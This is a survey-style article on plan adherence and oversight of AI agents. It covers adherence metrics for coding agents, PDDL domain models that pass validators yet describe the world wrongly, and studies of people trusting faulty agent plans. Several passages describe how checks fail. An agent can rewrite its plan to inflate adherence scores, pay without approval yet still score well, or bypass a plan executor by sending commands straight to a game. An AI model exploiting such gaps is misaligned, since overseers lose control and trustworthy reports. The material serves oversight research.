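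The developers of many programming agents write the plan and put it in the prompt. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 SWE-agent traces from four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) in eight settings. These were the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase removed, two with a phase added, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan repeated every five steps.

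They scored each trace on three measures:

- coverage, the share of planned phases that occurred at all
- order, the largest number of phases whose first occurrences were in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases
- fidelity, the number of planned phases divided by that number plus any other kinds of phase that occurred

The overall score is the cube root of coverage, order and fidelity multiplied together. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the patch without testing anything gets ½ for coverage, ½ for order and 1 for fidelity. Its overall score is 0.63, which is high for an agent that skipped every test.

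The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the four phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests without being asked. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, traces that fixed the issue had significantly higher scores than those that didn't. The other two models showed no significant difference.

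With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small still mostly found the relevant code, reproduced the bug, patched the code and validated the patch, in that order. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often didn't reproduce the bug, and the DeepSeek models usually just found the code and patched it. Devstral-small probably learned its routine in training, so the standard plan may have had little effect even when the model's trace matches it. An auditor therefore can't infer from a good match that the agent would follow a different plan as closely.

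In fact, when Liu and colleagues told the agents to patch first and reproduce the bug afterwards, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway.

All four models fixed fewer issues without the plan. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, even though it had followed the plan least. However, each model also fixed a few issues only when it had no plan. In those cases, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug, and it then kept changing the patch to pass that test.

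Overall, agents did worse with a plan that omitted a phase than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it normally used that phase to catch its own bad patches. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret. When the plan omitted reproduction, the model wrote its tool requests in the wrong format on 349 issues, and adding a summary at the end of the plan caused similar failures on 413. These failures seem to come from the model's sensitivity to prompt changes, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the plan.

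Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models, but it clearly raised adherence only for DeepSeek-V3. The other models' adherence scores stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues had suspected that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it, and these results give some support for this.

The agents' adherence was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the models are less likely to have seen in training. However, this comparison covered only 31 issues.

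### Subgoals, prose, checklists and PDDL

If agents treat a plan as advice, its wording may affect how useful it is. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to write a plan for a web agent: numbered subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode and a narrative. The comparison used 158 WebArena tasks that agents without a separate plan had failed in all 25 attempts. A model wrote one plan at the start, and the executor had five tries at the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once when the same model wrote and executed the plan.

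| Model | Subgoals | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.6 |

No format was best for every model. The differences were also tiny. Pseudocode led with Gemini by a single task, which is worth 0.6 points. Consistency varied more. GPT-4.1 mini solved the same share of tasks with subgoals as with a narrative, but repeated its successes in 75% of runs with the narrative and 42% with subgoals.

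Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with making these tasks achievable, because 45 of the 158 had at least one success. Some of these successes may be due to luck, because each task had 195 attempts in the planning experiments, compared with 25 in the original selection.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared plans in English with plans in PDDL on 104 tasks on live websites. With GPT-5 nano, the PDDL plans were shorter, averaging 4.4 subgoals against 5.5, and closer to plans based on experts' annotations. About 85% of the steps in the PDDL plans matched a step in the expert plan, compared with 71% for English. The PDDL plans were also easier to execute, though still slightly worse than the expert plans.

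The gain probably comes from the terse notation, because no planner or validator was involved. The model wrote the plan first and was then prompted to write preconditions and effects that made the plan consistent. A validator would accept such a plan, but this would not show that the plan was correct, because the preconditions and effects were written to fit it. In the cart example, by contrast, the table of actions existed before the plan.

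Even with the expert plans, the agent completed only 36% of tasks. One task was to find the current deals at an amusement park called Great Escape. The PDDL plan had three sensible steps, in which a reviewer would have found no fault: open the deals section, select the park, and extract the deals. But the executor searched Google, followed a link about a different park, and then failed three times to select the right one from a menu.

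Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-and-Patch*, found that plans that are easier to carry out can be harder to repair. They wrote plans in two formats, as prose with headings and numbered steps, and as data with a marker at the start and end of every field. Prose raised task success by 18 to 22 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 6 to 12 in a crafting game. But one of their two planners, which can fill gaps in a text without changing the rest, repaired failed plans more often when they had markers. It repaired 28% of failed plans with markers and 21% of those in prose on ALFWorld, and 16% and 5% in the game. The two formats failed on different tasks, so the repair figures are only roughly comparable.

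### When a departure matters

Low adherence can mean that an agent behaved badly, that it sensibly changed course, or that the checker misread the trace. One ALFWorld agent had to heat a tomato, and its plan gave alternative steps for finding it in the fridge or on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop, and had no reason to carry out every step of both alternatives.

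A checker also has to recognise a step when the plan and the action describe it in different words. An ALFWorld plan may tell the agent to "put" a mug in the coffee machine, while the simulation's command is to "move" it there. Oota and colleagues wrote rules for each benchmark to match such wording, and asked two people to judge 100 ALFWorld traces independently. They agreed on only 71. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.35 with each other, and 0.31 and 0.34 with the checker. The exact percentages for ALFWorld are therefore not very reliable, but a fall from about 40% to almost nothing is too large to be explained by checker errors alone.

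Liu and colleagues had a much easier labelling problem because they only had to sort single actions into phases. Their program and two human annotators agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99. But their measure is coarse, because it counts any new test written or run after the patch as validation, however bad the test is.

Neither method gives more weight to the steps that matter most. The table compares the payment agent's plan (read, ask, pay, file) with four possible traces. The second column applies the rule that Oota and colleagues used, and the third applies Liu and colleagues' formula, treating each action as a phase.

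| Trace | All steps in order? | Score | No payment before asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| read, check contract, ask, pay, file | yes | 0.93 | passes |
| read, ask, pay | no | 0.83 | passes |
| read, pay, ask, file | no | 0.91 | fails |
| read, pay, ask, pay, file | yes | 0.91 | fails |

In the last trace, the agent pays without permission, then asks for it and pays again. It passes the first check because that check allows extra actions, and the unauthorised payment counts as one. It also scores higher than the agent that forgot to file the invoice but did everything else properly. A firm that cares about approval should test for it directly, and use a general adherence score to decide which traces to examine, not to judge them. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend using adherence as a signal, not as a training target.

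Most of the models tested were small, open or both, and several date from 2025, so these results may not hold for stronger models. Those models may keep to their plans more often, or depart from them for better reasons, but these studies can't show which.

### Enforcement, revision and comparison

The most direct remedy is to let a program, instead of the model, decide which step comes next, as AgentSPEX does. The agent then can't pay before the approval step, as long as the payment tool is unavailable until that point. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a game-playing agent whose access isn't restricted in this way. It plays through a plan executor, which compares the screen with a prediction after each step and stops if they differ. But the agent can also send commands straight to the game, so only its instructions keep it from bypassing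 the executor.

Enforcing a plan makes an agent less flexible, and the effect on its success rate depends on the task. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 56% of the time when its plan could not change and 63% when it could revise the plan after each step. On SWE-bench, fixed plans did better than revisable ones with the other two models, by 6 and 8 percentage points.

A firm can allow plan revisions and record them. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) shows its plan to the user for approval before it starts work. If a test failure reveals a deeper problem, it can call the planner again for a revised plan. The auditor needs both versions, the time of the change and the reason for it. Someone also has to decide which changes require fresh approval, because asking every time would keep users busy with trivial changes, while never asking would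 mean the plan they approved is no longer the one in use.

Kumar and colleagues' plans make it easier to see when a plan needs revision. Each step includes its expected result, such as "Got 4 sand", which a program can compare with what happened. Finding the step to change is harder, because a mistake may not cause trouble until several steps later. Repairs worked less often when a model had to find the faulty part from the trace alone than when it could consult a correct plan.

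Letting an agent revise its plan also makes adherence scores easy to inflate. In Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, sequential plans had perfect adherence with all three models, probably in part because the agent could rewrite the remaining steps. An agent that can change its plan just before each action can get a perfect score whatever it does. The score is informative only if the agent's actions are also compared with the version of the plan that somebody approved.

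*Waypoint* (2026) treats an accepted plan as a record of what a developer authorised a coding agent to do. While reviewing plans, developers in the study added requirements, such as keeping deleted items in the trash for 30 days. With Waypoint's plan format, the agents implemented 31 of the 33 commitments that the researchers could assess. With their ordinary plans, they implemented 11 of 18. The numbers are small, but they suggest that adherence depends partly on how clearly the plan states what the developer cares about. *Waypoint* recommends that the record also show where the agent deviated from the plan and what it left out or didn't check.

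Checking an agent's trace against its plan, or against rules taken from the plan, does not restrict how the agent works. *AgentLTL* expresses such rules in temporal logic, so a program can test "no payment before approval" without relying on a model's judgment. The method comes from process mining, where analysts compare a company's event logs with its official procedures. Someone normally has to write the rules, but Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, automated that step with AgentPex, an AI tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks its traces against them. On 424 customer-service traces, AgentPex found violations that outcome-only scores had missed. Because it relies on a model, it can also misread a rule.

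Comparing an agent's actions with its declared plan after the run finds an unauthorised payment only once the money has gone. A firm can instead run the same check before each action and block any that break a rule. This enforces those rules and leaves the agent free to vary the rest of the plan. It may be a good compromise for an agent that pays invoices, which could read the contract first or file the invoice late but couldn't pay until a manager had agreed. The check doesn't show why the agent chose its actions, or whether it was following another plan that exists only inside the network.

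## Can a readable domain model be wrong about the world?

A validator checks a plan only against the domain model, so an agent can follow a valid plan exactly and still fail.

### A door that jams

Suppose the floor of bay A sags under a loaded cart and pinches the bottom of the door, so that the door opens only while the cart is empty. The table of actions omits this because its author had only seen the door opened before the cart was loaded. The validator therefore accepts the plan (load, open-door, move, unload). In the warehouse, the cart takes the parcel, but the motor can't open the door and the delivery stops. The table has no action for taking a parcel off the cart in bay A, so the planner can't produce a plan that empties the cart to free the door.

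To correct the model, an engineer needs a new statement, "cart empty", and four changes.

| Where | Change |
|---|---|
| initial state | add "cart empty" |
| open-door | new precondition: cart empty |
| load | new effect: cart no longer empty |
| unload | new effect: cart empty |

The validator now rejects the old plan with the message "open-door fails, missing: cart empty" and accepts (open-door, load, move, unload). The omission had also caused errors in every other program that used the table, including the causal-link analysis, which had allowed loading and opening the door in either order.

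The engineer can also get the correction wrong. If the engineer leaves out the change to the initial state, the planner reports that no plan exists, and somebody will probably investigate. If the engineer leaves out the new effect of load, the cart still counts as empty after loading, and the validator accepts the old plan again. People tend to notice when a model forbids too much, because work stops, but they tend not to notice when it allows too much until something jams.

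### What a machine can detect alone

| Fault | Example | What a program can detect without help |
|---|---|---|
| syntax error | a precondition uses a statement that the file never declares | the error and its location |
| well-formed model of a different problem | the missing precondition of open-door | only some cases, such as a goal that no plan can reach |
| correct model of a world that has since changed | the floor began to sag last winter | nothing from the file; a mismatch, if the executor has a sensor |

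A domain model can be wrong because someone made a mistake in writing it or because the world has changed since, and the file can be the same in both cases. The table was wrong from the start if the warehouse floor has always sagged, but it used to be right if the floor only began to sag last winter. A program that reads only the file can't distinguish these cases from each other, or from a correct model of a warehouse with a solid floor.

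An executor with a door sensor can detect that the door stayed shut after open-door, but somebody still has to find out whether the cause was the floor, a broken motor, a dirty sensor or the guard's lock. Records of past deliveries are of limited help because only a failed attempt can show that the model allows something impossible. A successful delivery can still show that the model forbids something possible.

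### How tests compare two descriptions

Tests of how well language models write PDDL mostly measure agreement with a human-written domain model, not with the real world. Researchers treat the human-written model as correct, describe it in English and check how much of it the language model recovers. To do this, they must decide when two PDDL models mean the same thing, and comparing the text isn't enough.

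Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, compare problem files, which contain the objects, the initial state and the goal. Suppose one file for the original cart problem has the goal "parcel at B", and another has "parcel at B, cart at B, door open". The test works like this:

1. Turn each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact, and links from each fact to its objects.
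2. Complete each goal with all the facts that hold in every goal state the agent can reach. The parcel can get to B only if the cart is there and the door is open, so the two goals become identical.
3. Look for a one-to-one renaming of the objects that makes the graphs match, because one file may use `parcel1` where the other uses `box`.

Zuo and colleagues proved that this test is exact, but they had to write an efficient version of step 2 for each domain and did so for only three. The test also assumes that both files use the same actions, so it can't find a missing precondition.

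To compare the actions themselves, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, swap plans between the two models. They generate a set of plans P with the true model and a set P′ with the new one, then validate each set in the other model. The score is

½ × (share of P valid in the new model + share of P′ valid in the true model).

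In the warehouse with the sagging floor, the true model has one plan, which opens the door first. The faulty table accepts that plan, so the first share is 1. But only one of the faulty table's two plans works in the true model, so the second share is ½. The score is 75%, and the low second share indicates that the faulty table allows too much. On larger problems, the test covers only a sample of the plans, so the score is an estimate.

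### From Planetarium to PDDLCoder

In *Planetarium*, by Zuo and colleagues, 96.1% of the problem files GPT-4o wrote were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model they tested, which they had trained further on the task, described the right problem in 34.2% of its files. The 25% to 34% range in Dantas and colleagues' review comes from these figures. Many of the errors were in notation, because the models kept adding object types that the domain didn't use.

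The results are now much better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave newer models about 60 Planetarium problems and up to two chances to repair each file. The table shows the percentage of files that passed the equivalence test.

| Model | No example in the prompt | One example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93 | 98 |
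| Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 |

Planetarium's three domains are old and well known. Rosa and colleagues also tried problems with time and numbers, where the two strong models' files passed all the automatic checks in 93% to 100% of cases but matched the reference file in only 7% to 25%. The rest may still be correct, because no equivalence test exists for those domains and the substitute is very strict. It rejected 23% of Opus 4.7's Planetarium files in the no-example test, all of which were equivalent to the reference.

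Writing the actions as well is harder. *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) had GPT-4 build the whole description in a fixed series of steps, and solved 10 of 15 tasks. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) let the model choose its own steps. The model receives an English description and the actions' names and main parameters, but no preconditions or effects. It can edit its files, run a parser and a planner, and have a second model check whether the resulting plan makes sense. Laule and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek v4 Flash on 106 problems from four domains, and executed each final plan in a simulation of the true domain.

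| Method | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| model plans directly, without PDDL | | | 27 | 79 |

PDDLCoder therefore solved 89.6% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for the better of two earlier pipelines and 74.5% for the best direct method. A parser or planner could detect most of NL2Plan's failures on its own, but in nine of PDDLCoder's 11 failures, the model was well-formed and the planner found a plan that didn't work. One or two of those nine may be due to the step that translates plans into the simulation's commands, which fails about 2% of the time.

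In one of the four domains, a robot sorts coloured rings on pegs. Models often omit a precondition when they write the actions, which lets the robot pull out a ring from underneath another. The second model can spot this error by reading the plan. When Laule and colleagues removed the second model's review, success in this domain fell from 93% to 40%.

A language model can learn from its training text how rings stack on pegs, but it has no information about the floor of bay A unless somebody provides it, and people leave a lot out. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, point out that a natural description of picking up a block wouldn't mention that the hand is no longer empty. The models they tested did worse as the descriptions became more natural. Those descriptions still contained enough information for a person to find a plan, but a firm's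 description of its warehouse from memory might not.

### High scores for incomplete models

A good score may also fail to show that a domain model is correct. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, report that a planner solved 93% to 95% of the test problems with the domain models their system generated. They count a problem as solved if the planner finds any plan in the generated model, whether or not the plan works in the true one, so the faulty warehouse table would get full marks.

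The paper also measured how many of the true preconditions and effects each generated model contained. In a domain called Movie, the models lacked 15% of the effects, yet the planner solved every problem. Overall, the generated models had an impressive 98% to 99% of the preconditions and 97% of the effects, but a single omission was enough to stop the cart. In Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with 109 preconditions and effects, the models that GPT-5 mini wrote lacked about eight of them, and the planner solved 33% of the problems.

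The system stops revising a model as soon as a planner solves one sample problem. This check can expose a missing effect or an overly strict precondition, but not a missing precondition, because removing preconditions only makes plans easier to find.

Oswald and colleagues' swap test does penalise models that allow too much, and the scores are lower. With GPT-5 mini and their fullest method, the average score was 71%, and 34 of 160 runs got a perfect score. The 160 runs covered eight domains, some of them new. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, so the best current models would probably do better.

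### Goals that the model cannot express

A firm that already has a good domain model may only need to translate goals from natural language into PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of a company that uses planning to test video games. More than half came from people who had never written PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct response to those was to explain that. A program accepted answers that matched a reference exactly, and an expert judged the other PDDL answers. Six models from 2025 got 92% to 96% right.

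The six language models wrote goals for requests that the domain couldn't express in 18 cases, and wrongly refused requests in nine. The unwarranted goals are the more dangerous mistake. Suppose a manager asks for the parcel to reach bay B before closing time. The warehouse domain model doesn't represent time, so a language model might just write "parcel at B". The planner would find a plan and the validator would accept it, even though the goal omits the deadline. A refusal would at least prompt the manager to ask why.

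### Symbols and what they stand for

In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) recommend giving agents a graph of goals and prerequisites that people can inspect, provided that it is grounded, meaning that each node stands for what it should in the agent's actual surroundings. Otherwise, they write, "an inspectable but misgrounded graph is no better than a fluent but unfaithful explanation".

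A graph can fail this condition even if all its prerequisites are right. Suppose the corrected warehouse model requires an empty cart, and a language model judges whether the cart is empty. If the language model is wrong, an auditor will see a tidy trace in which the agent checked the precondition, found it satisfied and opened the door. Leung and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure of such a system. They recommend that important steps rely on evidence from the environment, such as a reading from a scale under the cart, instead of the model's judgment.

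The comparison with an unfaithful explanation seems right for an auditor who approves a plan in advance, but too harsh in other respects. One agent played Minecraft using a goal graph that a language model had extracted from wiki pages and recipe files. With one model, it succeeded in 72% and 66% of runs on the two hardest groups of tasks, where no other method exceeded 12%. Adding errors to the graph lowered the success rate but didn't make the graph useless. This evidence comes from a single game and concerns performance rather than audit. After a failure, though, someone can check the graph's list of prerequisites and find the missing one, whereas a fluent explanation gives them nothing definite to correct.

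### The same fault in code

The function `deliver` has the same fault. It calls `cart.load` before `door.open`, which works only if the door opens with a loaded cart nearby. Neither the function nor the faulty table states this assumption, so a reader has no wrong line to find in either. But the table has a column for preconditions, and a reader who comes to the row for open-door can ask a warehouse worker whether "door closed" is the only one. A reader is less likely to think of that question when looking at the order of two function calls.

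The difference is larger once the door has jammed. A programmer can swap the two calls in `deliver`, but the functions for returns and restocking may make them in the same order, and each would then need its own repair. A better solution is to add a test inside `door.open()` that prevents the motor from starting while the cart is loaded. This, too, corrects the code in one place, and it protects every function that uses the door. But to find out which of those functions will now stop halfway, with a parcel stuck on the cart, the programmer has to analyse or run them all.

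With a declared model, the engineer makes the four changes and runs the validator on every stored plan. If the firm has 300 plans, the validator can list within seconds those that load the cart before opening the door, and the planner can then replace them. The main advantage that declarations keep when they are wrong about the world is that people can point to the missing precondition, correct it once and recheck everything that depended on it. This helps only after somebody has noticed the fault. The engineer should also confirm that the corrected model rejects the plan that jammed the door, since an incomplete correction may still accept it.

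### Confidence after a passed check

A firm has to weigh this advantage against the false confidence that a passed check can create. Dantas and colleagues call this problem false assurance and consider specification the bottleneck for safe agents. The Planetarium figures they cite are out of date for the strongest models, but the results for whole domain models still support the concern.

In Rosa and colleagues' experiments, the system accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain, had a solution, produced a plan that the validator VAL accepted, and passed a language model's comparison with the English description. With GPT-4.1 mini and one example in the prompt, 58% of the Planetarium files passed all five checks, but about a third of those described a different problem from the reference. With Opus 4.7, none of the files that passed did. Someone who sees only that a file passed all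 five checks can't tell whether about a third of such files describe the wrong problem or none do.

Adding checks is of limited help because most of them use the same file. The parser, the planner and the validator all take the table of actions as given, so their agreement is no evidence that the table is complete. Only the language model in Rosa and colleagues' system compared the file with something else, a description, and it wasn't reliable. When they judged 24 of its decisions by hand, they agreed with 13. In the other 11, it had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. A stronger model would probably do better, but it would still compare the file only with a description. If the description doesn't mention the floor, the firm can discover the fault only in the warehouse, for example by trying to open the door with a loaded cart before relying on the plan.

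## Do people find the faults in plans they can read?

When an automatic check can't show that a domain model is complete, a firm may ask somebody who knows the work to read the plan. European law also relies on people to oversee automated systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

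- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under EU product law. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly.

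Article 14 requires more than access, though it doesn't require a declared plan or set a minimum number of faults that overseers must find. An auditor who can open the file has access to a plan, but to understand it, they must also be able to work out what the agent will do and notice when that differs from what it should do.

### Trust in faulty plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. The researchers recruited 347 people online and gave each six everyday tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan of numbered steps for each task, then turned each main step into one action in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three were faulty. The results cover 248 of the participants, because the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check or produced mostly poor plans.

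The experiment varied two kinds of control independently. Half the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, and half could approve or change each action as the agent worked. This gave four groups of about 60, including one with both kinds of control and one with neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

The table shows how many of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each plan. The last column shows how often the agent got the right result in the group with no control at all.

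| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| make two currency trades | faulty | 84% | 0% |
| pay a credit card bill | faulty | 84% | 78% |
| book a television repair | faulty | 94% | 44% |
| set and change an alarm | sound | 95% | 95% |
| book return flights | sound | 86% | 98% |
| plan a trip to Japan | sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted faulty plans as often as sound ones, 87% of the time. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the agent usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite the fault in its plan. By contrast, the plan for the trip was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request.

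The currency task is the clearest failure. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, but the plan put both trades in one step. The system turned each step into a single action, so one trade never took place. The step makes sense in English, and a reader can find the fault only by remembering that each step becomes one action. The tutorial had explained this rule to the participants.

Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Editing helped a little with the currency trades, where the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged sound plans. With the alarm, the agent succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases when nobody could edit the plan, and in 75% to 82% when people could. Control during execution was more useful for the trip, raising success from 6% to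 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan. Both kinds of control made the work more demanding.

He and colleagues think people trusted the faulty plans because they were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. But the participants were not auditors, and they had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. GPT-3.5-turbo is very old by current standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers who rarely see a fault may become less careful.

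### Explanations and revised plans

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each person judged two plans from each of four sources. One was a classical planner, whose plans were always correct. The other three used GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of those plans to be correct.

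| Source | Correct plans | Plans people judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| classical planner | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 76% |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | 50% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with a revision | 50% | 69% |

Explanations improved people's judgement by a statistically significant amount. However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one told participants whether the plan was correct before they decided. With GPT-4o's plain plans, participants had to decide before learning the answer. The result therefore shows that people use a correct verdict when they are given one, but leaves open whether explanations help them find faults themselves. A validator can produce the same kind of verdict automatically, because the faulty plans either broke a precondition or missed the goal.

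For the revised plans, participants chose one of two lines and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from that point. The revised plans were no more likely to be correct. People's trust in the planner afterwards averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 without revision, and they judged fewer plans correctly, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study therefore only suggests that revision can raise trust without improving judgement. Chen and colleagues suspect that people expected the planner to correct itself and read the new version less critically. If so, a manager who asks an agent to revise a plan may trust the new version more even if it is no better.

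### Confidence and accuracy

People who review an agent's trace have similar difficulties. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants in three user studies checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a standard display of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors with serious effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

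This result is awkward for advocates of declarative plans, who also want requirements and assumptions written down. The time saved is useful, since an auditor who works faster can check more plans. But an auditor's confidence is poor evidence that a plan has no faults.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They too were confident but missed defects that caused no visible error. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. For the function `deliver`, a generic check would be to run a delivery and see whether the parcel arrives. Someone who suspected a hidden rule about time would run one at seven in the evening. The review also cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

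### Which notation people prefer

Wang and colleagues, who designed the workflow language AgentSPEX, showed 23 people the same workflow written in AgentSPEX and in the Python framework LangGraph, with the names hidden. Most participants had programmed before, but their experience of building agents varied.

They generally found the AgentSPEX version easier to read, and preferred it for finding the prompts and for starting a new workflow. Most would have chosen LangGraph for a complex workflow with many steps. In their comments, they called AgentSPEX "accessible to non-coders" and LangGraph "more rigorous".

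The survey measured preference and didn't test whether people could find faults. The payment workflow in YAML takes less than a minute to read, but many readers would probably miss that it pays the supplier even if the manager refuses. The preference for LangGraph is also a reason for caution, because auditors are most likely to need help with complex workflows.

Strobel and Kirsch (2014), in *Planning in the Wild*, asked eight people to find planted errors in PDDL. The participants knew some Lisp but had never used PDDL, and learned it from a half-hour tutorial. They then had six minutes to search a 54-line domain file containing 17 errors. On average, they found 7.6 errors in plain text and 10.3 in a similar file with syntax highlighting, which colours correct PDDL and leaves mistakes uncoloured. Even with highlighting, they missed about 40% of the errors.

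Highlighting does not reveal a missing precondition, and a parser can find syntax errors without a human reader. The study therefore provides little evidence about the faults that matter most to an auditor, and eight beginners are too few to measure anything precisely.

In another part of the study, participants answered questions about the types of object in a domain, with or without a diagram of those types. The diagram made them nearly twice as fast on most questions, but it saved no time on one that also required them to read the actions. Most participants were confused by that question because they had assumed that the diagram would be enough. Auditors could make the same assumption about a summary of a plan.

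### Asking why the agent didn't do something else

A domain model can help a reader ask more precise questions. Causal links explain what each step is for, but a person surprised by a plan usually has an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers questions of the form "Why this and not that?" Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) call the alternative the foil in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*.

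Suppose the agent plans to open the door and then load the cart, and the manager asks why it doesn't load first. A program can work out an answer from the domain model:

1. Put the two steps in the order the manager suggests.
2. Run the validator on the new plan.
3. If it fails, report the step and the missing condition. If it succeeds, compare the costs of the two plans.

The manager of the warehouse with the sagging floor learns from the validator's message that the door won't open while the cart is loaded. Both orderings work under the original table of actions, and each takes four steps, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. It should report this instead of inventing a reason.

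The manager's question can also expose a fault in the model. A worker who has seen the door jam might ask the same agent why it doesn't open the door before loading. If the agent answers that the order makes no difference, the worker knows the table is wrong. But this depends on someone asking about the right step, and the participants who trusted the currency plan had no reason to ask why it didn't use two steps.

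### Reconciling two pictures of the warehouse

In model reconciliation, the agent compares its own domain model with an estimate of what the person believes. It then points out, unprompted, only the differences that matter for the plan.

Let M be the agent's model, H the person's picture of it, and π a plan that is as cheap as any other in M. An explanation E is a set of corrections to H, all taken from M, that makes π as cheap as any other plan in the corrected picture. If C is the cost of a plan and C* the lowest possible cost, then

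C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E).

The program searches for the smallest E that satisfies this equation. In the warehouse, every action costs 1, and M is the corrected table for the sagging floor. The agent proposes (open-door, load, move, unload). The manager has never worked in this building and is wrong about three things.

| Agent's model | Manager's belief | Manager's shortest plan after this correction alone |
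|---|---|---|
| the cart can move only if the door is open | the cart can push through a closed door | 4 steps |
| the door opens only while the cart is empty | the load makes no difference | 3 steps |
| the door opens wherever the cart is | the door opens only while the cart is in bay A | 3 steps |

Before any correction, the manager expects the plan (load, move, unload), so opening the door looks like a wasted step. The first correction, that the cart can't move until the door is open, rules out this three-step plan. The shortest plans now have four steps, and the agent's plan is one of them. Neither of the other corrections has this effect alone, so the first correction is the smallest explanation.

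The manager still doesn't know about the empty cart, and in the corrected picture it makes no difference whether the agent loads before or after opening the door. If the manager asks why the agent doesn't load first, the agent also needs to give the second correction. It doesn't need to mention the third, which doesn't affect this delivery. A list of every difference would be easier to compute, but for a large model it could contain hundreds of items.

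The shortest explanation of a plan may stop making sense when the user learns more. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, but the user doesn't know this. At first, it is enough to tell the user that the robot must tuck its arm before moving. If the user later hears that the torso must be low too, the plan seems to lack a step for lowering it. A slightly longer explanation would say that the torso must be low and that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan then still makes sense whatever else the user learns about the robot's model.

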